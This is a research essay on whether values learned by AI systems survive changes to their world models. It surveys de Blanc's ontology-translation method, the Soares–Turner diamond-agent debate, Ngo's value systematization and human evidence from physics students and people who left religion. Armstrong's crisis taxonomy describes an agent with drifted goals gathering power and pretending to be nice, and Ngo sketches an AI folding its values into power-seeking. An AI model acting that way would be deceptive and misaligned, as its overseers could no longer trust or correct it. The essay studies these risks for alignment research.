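# Do learned values survive a changed world model? Rival predictions and the experiments that separate them

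## Learned values, world models and what changes in an ontology shift

AI systems acquire most of their knowledge in training, along with whatever preferences they have. A system can keep learning after its preferences have formed, and sometimes what it learns replaces the categories it used to represent the world. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, disagree about what happens to the preferences then. Some expect them to break or attach to something else, while others expect them to remain more or less intact. Experiments can help answer the question, provided that "value", "world model" and "survive" have fixed meanings.

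### World models and ontologies

The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how that change depends on an agent's actions. Under this definition, a world model has to keep whatever is useful for prediction and control, but it can leave out the rest of the world.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a test based on a network's internal activations. In their example, a camera films a living room and a neural network turns the footage into motor commands for a robot vacuum cleaner. By their definition, the network contains a world model if some simple function of its activations, such as a linear one, gives the robot's state on a floor plan of the room. It uses that world model if the state on the floor plan is enough to determine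 how the robot moves. A network could contain an accurate world model that has no effect on the robot's movement. They require only a representation of the current state, so a network can meet the definition without being able to simulate the results of its actions.

A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of thing, properties and relations it can represent, which is different from a set of beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner whose world model is a floor plan can represent walls and positions, but not upholstery or ownership. It can be wrong about where it is without any change in its ontology, but it cannot be right or wrong about who owns the sofa. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made the same distinction for scientific communities. In *The Road Since Structure* (1990), he argued that a conceptual scheme comes before beliefs and "supplies and bounds" the beliefs that its holders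 can form.

### An agent that values diamonds

The standard example in this literature is diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, uses it because the amount of diamond seems to have a precise definition, namely the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the article, programmers write the goal by hand. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, has described how training might produce an agent with a similar goal.

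Turner's imaginary agent begins as a large network that has learned to predict a great deal of data about the world, so it already represents diamonds among many other things. It then learns to move a robot body by imitating people. After that, it gets reward for approaching diamonds and a penalty for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that aren't diamonds. Turner expects this to strengthen whatever simple connection best separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. The obvious candidate runs from the diamond concept already in the world model to the decision to approach. It would work something like the rule "if diamond nearby, then approach", with a stronger push to approach the more strongly the concept activates.

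That connection is a learned value, a lasting influence, acquired in training, that steers an agent's choices toward or away from some kind of thing. Turner calls these values "shards" and, in a comment under *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a post critical of the proposal, describes them as "contextually activated influences on the agent's decision-making". An agent can have many of them, and the imaginary agent also picks up weaker pulls toward power, games, reward and human approval. Having a value doesn't mean maximising it. In another essay, Turner treats values as "a sort of contextual wanting" and calls literal value maximisation a type error, roughly a category mistake.

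The referent of a value or concept is the thing in the world that it is about. For the diamond agent, the referent is lumps of four-bonded carbon, not the word "diamond", the camera image or the activations inside the network. If the penalties for sapphires failed during training, the agent may have learned to value shiny stones in general, and then shiny stones are the referent. Whether a value survives is a separate question from whether it was the value anyone wanted. An agent that still values shiny stones after every change to its world model has kept its value, even though it is misaligned.

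Suppose that during training, the agent's world model represents atoms but nothing smaller, so carbon is a basic kind in it. In Arbital's toy example, each carbon atom is represented by a "6" followed by a list of the atoms bound to it, and diamond is any 6 whose list contains exactly four more 6s. Then the agent learns nuclear physics. In its new world model, atoms have parts, a carbon nucleus has six protons and a variable number of neutrons, and carbon is no longer a basic kind.

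de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, put the problem this way: if an agent's goal refers to the states or objects in its ontology, and the agent replaces the ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined. The agent has to settle what the goal means before it can plan. De Blanc's case is an agent that keeps a region at a certain temperature, understands temperature as the movement of atoms, and then adopts a quantum ontology that may not mention atoms at all.

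De Blanc assumed a goal that programmers had written in terms of an ontology they understood, then sketched a procedure for translating goals between ontologies. The Arbital article makes the same assumption. A commenter on the article objects that whatever process taught the agent what a term refers to could keep working after the agent's model of physics changes, so its beliefs about the referent would adjust along with everything else. For learned values, the open question is whether anything inside a trained network makes that adjustment.

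### New facts, redescriptions and broken kinds

Suppose the agent learns that a mine in Botswana holds more diamonds than any place it has visited. Presumably it sets off for Botswana. Its behaviour changes a great deal, but its ontology stays the same because it has learned a new fact about mines, places and diamonds, which were already in its world model. Kuhn draws the same distinction in the history of science, between developments that require "local taxonomic change" and developments that do not. The distinction doesn't depend on how surprising the fact is. An experimenter could convince the agent that every diamond on Earth had vanished overnight, and its ontology would still be the same.

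Nuclear physics changes an agent's list of kinds. In a simplified universe where every carbon nucleus has six protons and six neutrons, an agent that used to represent carbon as a basic kind of atom now represents it as an arrangement of smaller things. The old and new kinds have exactly the same members, because everything the agent classed as carbon is an atom with a six-proton nucleus, and nothing else is. The change redescribes the kind but leaves it intact. Physicists did the same to heat when they identified it with disordered kinetic energy, the example in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. They also did it to light when they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, and nobody concluded that light didn't exist. The philosopher Steven Savitt calls such cases ontologically conservative theory change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*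 explains.

When a new world model only redescribes what the old one represented, a learned value has one sensible counterpart in the new model. The value may still fail to carry over, because training tied its influence to the old representation and the new one may not trigger it. This could happen early, since on Arbital's account an AI would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of. The outcome also depends on which level of the world model changes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that everything humans value seems to exist in high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs, which is why people can keep their values when their understanding of physics changes. It leaves open, in a footnote, what happens when the high-level model itself changes.

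Unlike the simplified universe, the real one contains carbon-14, whose nuclei have eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. Training did not settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 is a diamond in the sense the agent cares about, because the old world model did not distinguish between isotopes. The new model splits the category the agent valued, and more measurement cannot settle whether the agent should value both kinds of diamond. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone might know everything about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees.

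Splits of this sort have happened in science. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that "mass", as Newtonians used it, referred partially to each of two quantities that relativity distinguishes, without referring determinately to either. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this example.

A valued kind can also merge with another. An agent might value mined diamonds but not laboratory-grown ones, then move to a world model that contains only four-bonded carbon and so doesn't distinguish them. Or the new world model may have no place for the kind at all. Psychiatry, for example, dropped demons from theories of mental illness instead of redescribing them. The entry on ontological crises at LessWrong, an online forum, gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals built on that faith no longer refer to anything.

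An ontology shift occurs when a new world model redescribes, splits, merges or drops the kinds in the old one. New facts stated in the old terms don't count. A value still refers to the same thing after a kind is redescribed, but splitting, merging or dropping the kind leaves open what the value now refers to. When the diamond agent learns nuclear physics, its new model both redescribes carbon as atoms with six protons and splits it into isotopes.

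The border between redescribing something and abolishing it isn't firm. W. V. O. Quine doubted that explaining pain as a state of the body really differs from giving up pain in favour of states of the body. Whether a discovery redescribes or abolishes something can also depend on the value. Arbital describes an agent that cares, in effect, only about diamond made of fundamental carbon. When that agent discovers protons, it learns that nothing it valued exists. An agent that cares about the stuff in rings and drill bits can make the same discovery and still have what it values.

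### What it takes for a value to carry over

A value carries over through an ontology shift if it keeps the same referent, keeps a similar weight against the agent's other values, and still steers the agent's choices toward that referent. Each of these can fail separately.

If the diamond agent learns physics and its goal then attaches to six-proton nuclei in general, only the referent fails. The agent now collects soot, planning as carefully and giving up as much for it as it once did for diamonds, so a test that measured only the strength of its motivation would miss the problem. Where a kind has split, "same referent" can apply only to the uncontroversial cases. The Arbital article suggests something similar when it separates rebinding the goal to at least carbon-12 from ruling on edge cases.

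Weight is the rate at which the agent trades the valued thing for other things it values. Before the lesson, the agent would abandon a winning chess position to reach a diamond. Afterwards it still recognises diamonds and still prefers having them to not having them, but it finishes the game first. In Turner's picture, this could happen if the push toward a diamond depends on how strongly the concept activates. A new representation that activates the old connection more weakly would then leave the agent with the same value at a lower weight.

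The effect on action fails when the value no longer influences choices that it used to govern. An agent of realistic size thinks about atoms when it does chemistry and about nuclei when it does nuclear engineering. If the agent values diamonds, it still chooses as before when offered a diamond or a game of chess. But if it runs a reactor, where its plans mention only nuclei and neutrons, it may feed its own diamonds into the core because nothing in the plan registers as a diamond. Turner raises a related worry about a robot that discovers it is running on a scattered set of servers. It may value being near diamonds as much as ever, but it is unclear what would now count as near.

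For a value to have the "same effect", the way it turns beliefs into choices must stay fixed, though the agent's movements can change. The agent that left for Botswana behaved quite differently but had the same value throughout. Attributing a change in behaviour to a change in values therefore requires knowing separately what happened to the beliefs.

### Forcing a shift, and what people expect to happen

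An induced ontology shift is one that experimenters cause, and they have three ways to do it.

In editing, researchers alter the weights or activations that hold part of a trained network's world model. For the diamond agent, they would change how it represents carbon and try to leave the rest alone. Edits vary in belief depth, which is roughly how much the implanted claim affects the model's other reasoning.

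In retraining, researchers train the network further on material that assumes the new ontology, such as physics texts in which carbon is always a nucleus with six protons. This can adjust weights throughout the network, so it may change the value directly as well as through the world model.

Researchers can change the environment, without altering the network's internals, until the agent's old categories stop predicting well. For example, they might give the diamond agent stones that pass every chemical test for diamond but differ in weight, and let it work out isotopes for itself.

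The literature contains two broad expectations about what happens to learned values under a large ontology shift. The fragile-values camp expects them to break, scatter or change referent, while the robust-values camp expects them mostly to carry over. The names describe general tendencies rather than defined groups.

Three more specific views say why a value would or wouldn't survive:

- The mechanism-based view holds that the outcome depends on which internal representations a value reads from and whether the shift alters them. It can side with either camp, case by case.
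- The co-adaptation view holds that values and world model develop together and adjust to each other, so values survive changes that come gradually. It draws on shard theory, a perspective that stresses what AI training has in common with human learning. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduces Quintin Pope as a leading researcher behind the theory.
- The natural-abstraction view holds that the structure of the world leads different learners to the same concepts, so values tied to those concepts survive. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's model.

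## Why learned values might break when the world model changes

The fragile-values camp doubts that a trained agent will have a good way of carrying its values from old categories to new ones. Some of the arguments apply to ontology shifts in general, and others to the shift that occurs when an agent becomes able to think about its own motives.

### Translating a goal from four squares to five

De Blanc tested a translation on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays in place if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility function U assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. Because the agent's goal is to stand at the right end, U gives 1 to the fourth square and 0 to the others. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five squares,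 but U is defined only for the states of the four-square model.

The proposed solution is a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent evaluates a new state by finding the corresponding old state and looking up its utility, so the new utility function is U∘φ (apply φ, then U). The map can be probabilistic. If a new state corresponds to each of two old states with probability one half, its utility is the average of theirs.

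The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, and wanted nearly identical models to yield a nearly one-to-one map. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write each model as a set of matrices. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of every next state from every current state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
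2. Introduce a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, it need not be a true inverse.
3. Check how well each model can simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back. This should match the new model's own prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ (0 marks the old model and 1 the new). The same should hold in the opposite direction.
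4. Check that the sensor readings agree as well, so that A₀φ is close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ is close to A₀.
5. Add up the mismatches, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Then adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.

A simple program did the last step by starting from random values and making small improvements. It reached several different solutions from different starting values. The table gives the best of ten runs, and its last column shows the result of applying the same map to a goal the agent didn't have.

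| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility when the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal had been old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives the translation because the agent can sense the right end in both models, so any map that sent the new right end somewhere else would get the sensor readings wrong. The inner squares all look the same and differ only in their distances from the ends, and their translation is not unique. The new middle square corresponds about equally well to two old squares, so an agent that had wanted old square 2 would acquire a half-strength preference for the new middle square, which it had never represented before. A round trip through both maps returns the middle square to itself only 28% of the time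 and to each of its neighbours about 36% of the time. De Blanc describes the round trip as close to the identity, which is true of the ends but not of the middle square.

The goal itself is also ambiguous. "Stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left wall" pick out the same square in a four-square corridor but different squares in a five-square one. De Blanc mentions the square one step short of the end as a barely plausible answer, since the corridor turned out to be longer than expected. The programmer of a hand-written goal can say which rule was meant, but a trained agent may have learned either, because both would have earned the same reward.

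srconstantin (2015), in *What’s a good ontology?*, reads the proposal as saying that small changes of ontology should yield nearly equivalent utility functions, and adds that a great deal of work remains on which changes leave a model's answers the same. In the original, near-equivalence is a requirement that the map ought to meet, with one toy example in support. The method also takes too much computation to use on large ontologies. It therefore offers some reassurance about small shifts and none about large ones.

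### How badly a crisis can go

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong thought this approach sensible and asked what would happen if it failed. He imagined an agent that believes in Newtonian physics and maximises pleasure over time, then learns relativity, under which elapsed time depends on motion. Depending on how the agent redefines "time" in the new theory, it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

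Armstrong distinguished five outcomes. In the most extreme, the agent can no longer make sense of the world. He considered this harmless, and also very unlikely because the agent's own observations and deductions presumably caused the crisis. In a less extreme case, the agent still understands the world, but the crisis has scrambled its utility function so much that nothing it does makes a difference to its utility. For example, it might assign wildly different values to microscopic arrangements that it cannot control. Armstrong rated the danger of this outcome as low.

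The danger is very high if the utility function is alien but the agent can still affect its value. The agent would have reason to gather power and pretend to be nice, as it would with almost any goal, though the goal might be bizarre enough for people to notice. Armstrong gave his highest danger rating to the old utility function plus a lot of noise, because people would struggle to detect the change. With a little noise, the danger is still high, but some safety precautions in the original function might keep working.

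A completely broken value can therefore be less dangerous than one that is mostly intact. An experiment that can detect only completely broken values would miss the cases that worried Armstrong most.

Commenters disputed the milder end of the scale. One argued that an agent whose values had become very hard to influence would not become inactive, because it could still gather resources in case it found a way to influence them. Another suggested that when the top-level preferences no longer favour any option, a subsystem with a narrow job, such as managing memory, could end up directing the whole agent. Something similar could easily happen in an agent with many learned values. If the diamond agent's strongest value stops working, its weaker desires for power, games and human approval remain and now determine what it does.

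A further objection was that an agent built around a fixed ontology can never abandon it. The LessWrong page *ontology identification* describes such an agent, which represents every hypothesis as a simulation in the classical physics of 1900, though its universe follows nuclear and quantum physics. Its utility function always applies to its own simulations, but the connection between those simulations and actual diamonds fails. A neural network has no such fixed ontology, so it could either lose the connection in this way or go through the kind of crisis de Blanc describes.

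In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong placed ontology changes on the same scale as more ordinary surprises. A car in a slightly different colour is an easy case because there is only one sensible way to extend the concept, but in extreme ontology changes it may be unclear what to do. He connected this to Nate Soares's idea that at some point an AI's capabilities will become much easier to generalise than its values.

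### What reflection does to a diamond value

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this pessimism to Turner's plan for training an agent to value diamonds. He argued that a robot that only has to walk up to diamonds never learns to think. If the tasks require thinking, reward also strengthens goals that have nothing to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The diamond training may also attract the agent to glittering things, to stones cut in a particular style, or to being near diamonds rather than to diamonds existing. While the agent is simple, most of these correlates lead to the same behaviour, so it doesn't yet matter which one it learned.

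Soares expected the plan to fail once the agent starts to reflect. Its own motives then become part of its world model, where it can compare and revise them, and it finds conflicts among them. His analogy is that most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by caring about distant people as much as those in front of them, or by deciding that closeness shouldn't matter and caring less about those in front of them. We can't predict their choice from their earlier behaviour or from the strength of their feelings. For example, someone who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group but is quietly uneasy about it may keep the unease and drop the enjoyment.

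A participant in a later forum discussion made a similar argument about language models. Developers train a model to play a helpful character, and this training combines circuits that the model first learned for predicting text. A smarter model might look at those circuits, conclude that the character was only one way to satisfy them, and find a better one. An opponent replied that the circuits and the character are the same thing described at two levels, so the model has nothing separate to reinterpret. On this view, a model that did go wrong in this way would be showing an ordinary failure to generalise.

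Turner agreed with Soares that the agent would acquire other values and that its diamond value might form badly, which he regarded as one of the main ways his plan could fail. But he saw no reason for the other values to displace the diamond value rather than coexist with it. Suppose that by the time the agent reflects, it makes most of its decisions based on whether they lead to more diamonds. If it considers rewriting itself to pursue a tidier goal that doesn't produce diamonds, it will predict fewer diamonds and reject the rewrite. Turner accepted that reflection can eliminate a value that directly opposes other strong ones, as contempt for a rival group opposes kindness. But wanting diamonds and wanting staples conflict only over materials and energy, which an agent can divide between the two.

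This reply assumes that the diamond value is strong when reflection begins and active during reflection. Training on mazes and chess doesn't guarantee that the value will be active then. One commenter thought that drives close to the agent's planning machinery, such as doing science or seeking power, would have the advantage during reflection. The reply also assumes that the agent sees the loss coming. Turner describes an agent that evaluates a plan and foresees its consequences, but an agent's ontology can shift without the agent considering a plan to change it. The diamond agent studies physics because physics helps it predict things, and it already believes in isotopes by the time it could object to them.

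Even an agent that looks ahead has to judge "fewer diamonds" with whatever concept of diamond it has at that moment. If the shift has already split or displaced the concept, the safeguard is damaged too. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) offers two partial answers. In his story, the value steers the agent toward prototypical diamonds, so it doesn't have to define the edge cases. Every reward in training also credits the diamond concept, which keeps the concept in use while the rest of the world model grows. Turner calls this "job security". Prototypes deal well with carbon-14, since ordinary diamonds remain good examples. They help less if the new world model has no category for diamond at all, and the rewards protect the concept only while they continue. Turner lists "catastrophic ontological shift during jumps in reflectivity" as an open question.

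Soares and Turner disagree partly about what would count as success. Soares had in mind MIRI's original problem, which in Arbital's version calls for a program that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. Turner wanted an agent that makes a lot of diamonds among other things, and he considered a pure maximiser "anti-natural". If reflection cut the diamond value's weight by a third, the agent would fail Soares's standard but might still meet Turner's.

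### Which concepts hold up

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asks which human values would still make sense to someone who understood the world much better. For example, a person might dislike betting enough to give up some money to avoid it, which is unusual but coherent. If that person then learns that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet, "betting" stops looking like a basic category. Ngo worries that many human values will stop making sense in the same way. On his account, they grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which themselves evolved as proxies for reproductive success, and rules of thumb tend to depend on messy concepts.

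A commenter objected that betting can still be told apart from buying groceries, because betting is high-risk and buying groceries isn't. This seems right. Putting two things in the same category doesn't erase the difference between them, and a person can understand decision theory and still avoid gambling. Ngo's worry is stronger where the old distinction plays no role in the better world model, or where it turns out never to have covered the new cases.

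*Science-informed normativity* (2022), also by Ngo, gives an example in which two people with almost the same values diverge after the same discovery, because it raises a case their values don't cover. Both refuse to coerce others, and both come to see themselves as made up of subagents that care about different things, such as career, relationships and morality. They then have to decide whether it is coercion when the moral subagent uses guilt to control the others. One decides that only coercion of other people counts. The other decides that internal coercion counts too, and stops letting the moral subagent dictate to the rest.

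A shift can also bring values closer together. An egoist who comes to believe that personal identity is a matter of degree may start to care about other people who are partly the same person as the egoist, which brings the egoist's values closer to a utilitarian's. Ngo leaves open how often values converge or diverge, and he needs the word "reasonable" to rule out silly reformulations, such as pretending that the old ontology is still true. Training doesn't guarantee that a network will reformulate its values reasonably. If Ngo's divergent cases are typical, two networks that behaved almost identically before a shift could behave quite differently after it, even if each still had recognisable values.

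Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) proposes a process that could change values even when the old concepts still work. He defines value systematization as learning to represent previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. A person who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and begin lying when it is useful. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to treat all three as special cases of gaining power over the world. A preference for simplicity drives the process, and conservatism, Ngo's term for the tendency to preserve existing values and goals, limits it.

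Ngo adds that a value is simple or complex relative to the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world. An ontology shift can therefore make a rival value simpler to represent without changing what the original value refers to. Diamonds would still exist and the agent would still recognise them, but it might now have a simple concept, such as "strongly bonded solids", that covers diamonds and several other things it likes.

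Ngo doesn't expect this to be extreme. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network's representations slowly by default. Artificial networks are also less limited by space and data than brains are, so early human-level AIs may have less need to simplify than people do. Even a superintelligence would presumably keep concepts at many scales, so its simplest values needn't be about arrangements of molecules. Ngo admits the whole idea is very speculative.

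### Whether a terminal value can break at all

Thane Ruthenis, another alignment writer, replied to Ngo that ontology shifts don't harm real values. When people discover a problem with something they thought they valued, he sees three possibilities. The concept may pick out something real, which they go on valuing. They may have valued something that merely accompanied it, which they now pursue directly. Or the supposed value may have been a useful means to other ends, and they change the means. A child who learns that his mother hasn't baked the promised cake doesn't stop valuing cake. Ruthenis treats loss of religious faith the same way, as a change in beliefs and policies that leaves terminal values, the things a person values for their own sake, unchanged.

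A critic asked about a robot that cares only about conscious experience and learns that its universe contains none and never could. Ruthenis accepted that the universe is worthless to that robot and held that its values haven't changed. This is consistent, but it wouldn't help anyone who was relying on the robot to do something.

He raised a similar objection to systematization, asking why a mind that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W instead. It might use W as a shortcut, he argued, but it would keep checking W against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that new abstractions can alter the old concepts. For example, before Darwin, people had a vague, partly theological idea that organisms fitted their environments, and evolutionary theory changed what "fitness" meant.

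Ruthenis and Ngo also disagreed about an example involving a gear. Ruthenis held that someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute will still want that after learning what the machine is for. Ngo thought the person might come to care about whichever gear drives the piston, and not mind if someone replaced the original with a copy. Ruthenis saw this as the person discovering what they had valued all along. His considered view was that a value won't change if it doesn't conflict with other values and the agent's model of the valued thing is correct at the level where the value applies. Ngo agreed, but he thinks every agent's ontology is incomplete, so an agent that wants well-defined preferences across many situations has reason to systematize its values.

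Whether Ruthenis's original claim is empirical depends on what he means by a value. At one point he suggests that values might be "defined by being robust to ontology shifts". Under that definition, no experiment could count against him. If the diamond agent lost interest in diamonds after learning new physics, that would show that it had never valued them.

Elsewhere he describes terminal values as the cognitive structure that a comprehensive model of the agent would identify as such. Under this description, the claim that learned values always survive could turn out to be false, so it can be tested. Researchers would have to say before the shift what the agent values, using its internal representations or its choices in a wide range of cases, and then check whether it still pursues that thing afterwards. If they can name the "real" value only after seeing the result, the claim is again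 true by definition.

Ruthenis's position follows the Humean tradition, which holds that learning about the world may show people how to satisfy their desires but shouldn't change those desires (Oxford University Press, 2015). This is a standard of rationality, so it also doesn't predict what further training will do to a network that uses many of the same weights for its world model and its values.

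### Which shifts should do damage

None of these arguments implies that every ontology shift damages learned values. If a new world model only describes an existing kind in new terms, de Blanc's maps should be nearly one-to-one and Ruthenis's conditions may well hold. If a value broke anyway, that would be some evidence for the mechanism-based view.

The fragile-values camp should expect damage when a new world model splits, merges or drops a category that the agent relied on. The damage should mostly affect cases that the old model left open, like the middle square of the corridor, and not those that perception settles. It should also be erratic, so that agents that started with very similar values end up with different ones. The camp has most reason to expect trouble when an agent's model of itself changes, because all its values are then open to revision at once.

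It is less clear whether the damage grows with capability. More capable agents presumably go through more and larger shifts. Soares expects things to get worse as the agent becomes smarter and more reflective, because that is when the correlations break down. Turner's account implies that the damage rises and then falls, with the greatest risk while an agent can revise its ontology but can't yet predict how the revision will affect its values. If early human-level AIs are conservative, as Ngo expects, the damage would vary less with capability.

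Experiments that vary reflection could separate these predictions. If a small network keeps its values after learning about isotopes, that would be evidence against the view that a split kind is enough to break them, because a network's categories can split without reflection. It would be weaker evidence against Soares, who can reply that he expected the trouble later.

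## Why learned values might carry over

The robust-values camp relies mainly on the co-adaptation and natural-abstraction views. Co-adaptation could protect any value, however odd the thing valued, as long as the world model changes gradually. Natural abstraction could protect a value even through a sudden change, but only if the thing valued is a natural category, one that different learners would arrive at. Stones found on Tuesdays are not such a category, so an agent that valued collecting them would have to rely on co-adaptation.

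### A learner with many ontologies

De Blanc's agent replaces a four-square model of its corridor with a five-square one and then has to translate its goal. Quintin Pope doubts that people or neural networks ever swap ontologies like this. On Pope's account, a learner has a distribution over many possible ontologies and uses whichever seems appropriate at the time. A carpenter can think of a table as furniture, as timber or as a load on the floor without giving up any of these descriptions. Learning quantum mechanics extends the distribution into a new region, but the learner can still use the classical ontology for everyday tasks such as catching a bus. Pope's view is that the distribution widens in small steps like this throughout learning, so existing values can usually accommodate the changes.

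Pope thinks this explains why people don't seem to suffer much from ontological crises. Without it, evolution would have had to build special machinery for handling them, which seems unlikely because our ancestors never had to deal with anything like the discovery of quantum mechanics.

Pope thinks about values in the same way. Someone who reflects on fairness twice may give two different accounts of it, and Pope regards the search for the true one as a type error, like asking which sample from a Gaussian distribution is the real one. An AI and a person could then have values that overlap a good deal without matching exactly. If an agent answers a question about its values differently after an ontology shift, the experimenter needs to know how much its answers varied before the shift to tell whether the value has changed.

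The account works best when the old ontology stays in use. It gives less reason to expect the diamond agent's value to carry over to running a reactor, where the agent's ability to think about diamonds as it would in a jeweller's shop doesn't help. If the agent learned nuclear physics gradually, while handling stones it already cared about, its diamond value could have spread to the new descriptions. There is less reason to expect this if it learned the physics from a textbook and never connected it to those stones. A distribution can also lose regions, as when psychiatrists stopped using demons to explain anything.

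### How values form on a growing world model

In shard theory, the brain starts learning concepts before it forms values based on them. On AXRP, Pope says that the genome specifies the structure of the brain's cortices at birth, but that this structure contains little information about behaviour. On this view, people aren't born with a concept of diamonds, or of their own sister. The brain builds such concepts by learning to predict sensory input. Reward then strengthens the computations that led to it, many of which already use these concepts.

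A value that forms in this way doesn't need a definition of its object, because it uses a concept that the learner already maintains for prediction. When the diamond agent learns that some diamonds are brown, its concept improves, and the value uses the improved concept without any translation. This is the main attraction of the co-adaptation view, and it depends on the learner refining the old concept instead of building a separate one.

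Pope sees a close parallel between the brain and language models, which get most of their abilities from predicting text. A smaller amount of reinforcement learning then directs those abilities toward useful behaviour. But the brain's reward circuitry supervises a person's thinking throughout life, whereas developers have usually trained a model to predict text first and applied reinforcement learning afterwards. Pope saw research that mixed human preferences into the prediction stage as a step toward supervising models throughout their training, as the brain does with its own learning.

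Values can adapt to a changing world model only while some process is still shaping them. If a developer later trains a model on new physics texts with no signal about preferences, the world model changes but nothing directly maintains the values. Evidence from people may not apply to that case, because human reward circuitry stays active throughout life.

Pope also distinguishes between values that shape which plans occur to people and values that shape how they rank those plans. As an example of the first, people asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. An ontology shift might affect the two differently. Ranking two options requires recognising the valued thing in each, while a tendency to think of decent plans may be spread over many habits. An experiment that only offered an agent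 a choice between options could miss changes in the plans it comes up with unprompted.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that the plans people think of also reflect what is easy or familiar. Pope answered that a value is something people endorse in themselves, partly because others encourage it. A programmer who is better at Python than JavaScript would happily take a pill that reversed this, but wouldn't take one that made them a worse person.

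In Pope's account of moral philosophy, a person's old values affect whether and how they adopt a new one. Suppose someone must choose between charities, and their ordinary values against stealing and killing don't help. Classical utilitarianism gives an answer, but it also has implications for stealing and killing. According to Pope, the old values in effect negotiate with the new one. The person looks for cases where utilitarianism conflicts with what they already care about, then modifies it, restricts it to choices like the one between charities, or rejects it. In Ngo's value systematization, the same situation ends with the broad new value absorbing the old ones. Pope's account requires the old values to be active while the person considers the new one, which Turner also had to assume in the dispute over diamonds.

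### What happens to people who learn physics

The only evidence so far about how minds with rich values handle large ontology shifts comes from people. In one online exchange, a commenter observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after an introductory course in quantum mechanics. Another participant stressed how large a shift this is, from the single history of classical physics to a world where many things happen at once and physics describes how much weight each has, at least on the reading of quantum mechanics that this participant favoured.

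A course in quantum mechanics greatly changes students' model of fundamental physics, but their model still contains their friends and favourite paintings. As Demski and Garrabrant noted, the things people value seem to exist in high-level models. People who think learned values are fragile can therefore also predict that the students will keep their values, because the course redescribes friends without splitting or eliminating the concept. The example counts against the claim that any large shift will break values, but few people defend that claim.

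The two sides also disagreed about what would cause goals to change. One side thought that greater intelligence brings ontology shifts, some of which change goals. The other replied that the students had gone through the shift and kept their goals, so if a vastly more intelligent agent did change its goals, the cause might be its intelligence, with the new ontology only a side effect. The same problem arises in AI, because a more capable model usually differs from its predecessor in both its world model and its training, so comparing the models can't show which difference changed its values.

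A different critic argued that human values look stable only because humans are limited. People once seemed to value sex and children together, and contraception allowed them to have one without the other. But contraception gave people a new option and did not change the categories they used to understand the world. It shows that behaviour can change a great deal without an ontology shift, and that two values can be separate even if they have always gone together.

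### What happens to people who lose their faith

Opponents of the physics example usually bring up religion. A believer who stops believing in God loses something that mattered in everyday life, so the new world model seems to lack a kind of thing the person valued. Psychologists have studied what such people keep from their religion, which they call religious residue.

*Religious residue* (2021), by Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues, compares people who are religious, people who used to be and people who never were. The first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom had left a religion (Young 2020, *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*). On measures such as how helpful they considered themselves, the formerly religious fell between the other two groups. The second study let 1,626 people donate part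 of their payment to Save the Children, and the three groups ranked in the same order. Some of them also volunteered time for an extra survey, but there the currently religious gave more than both other groups. The third study used data on 31,604 people in New Zealand, where those who left religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

Young objects that the first two studies asked people about religion at the start, which might have made religious and formerly religious participants act more generously. She also points out that many people who were never religious volunteer, so volunteering may last because it matters to people's identity in its own right. If so, the New Zealanders' value survived the loss of belief in God, but perhaps only because it never depended on that belief, which would fit the mechanism-based view.

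Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. Gayman (2021), in *‘Residue effect’*, describes research by Philip Schwadel and colleagues using four waves of a survey of young Americans. The survey followed participants for 10 to 11 years, from adolescence to their mid-to-late twenties, according to *Faith still shapes morals and values*, an article in The Conversation by members of the research team. Those who left religion cared less about security, conformity and tradition than those who stayed, but more than those who had never been religious. For benevolence, the difference between leavers and the never religious wasn't statistically significant.

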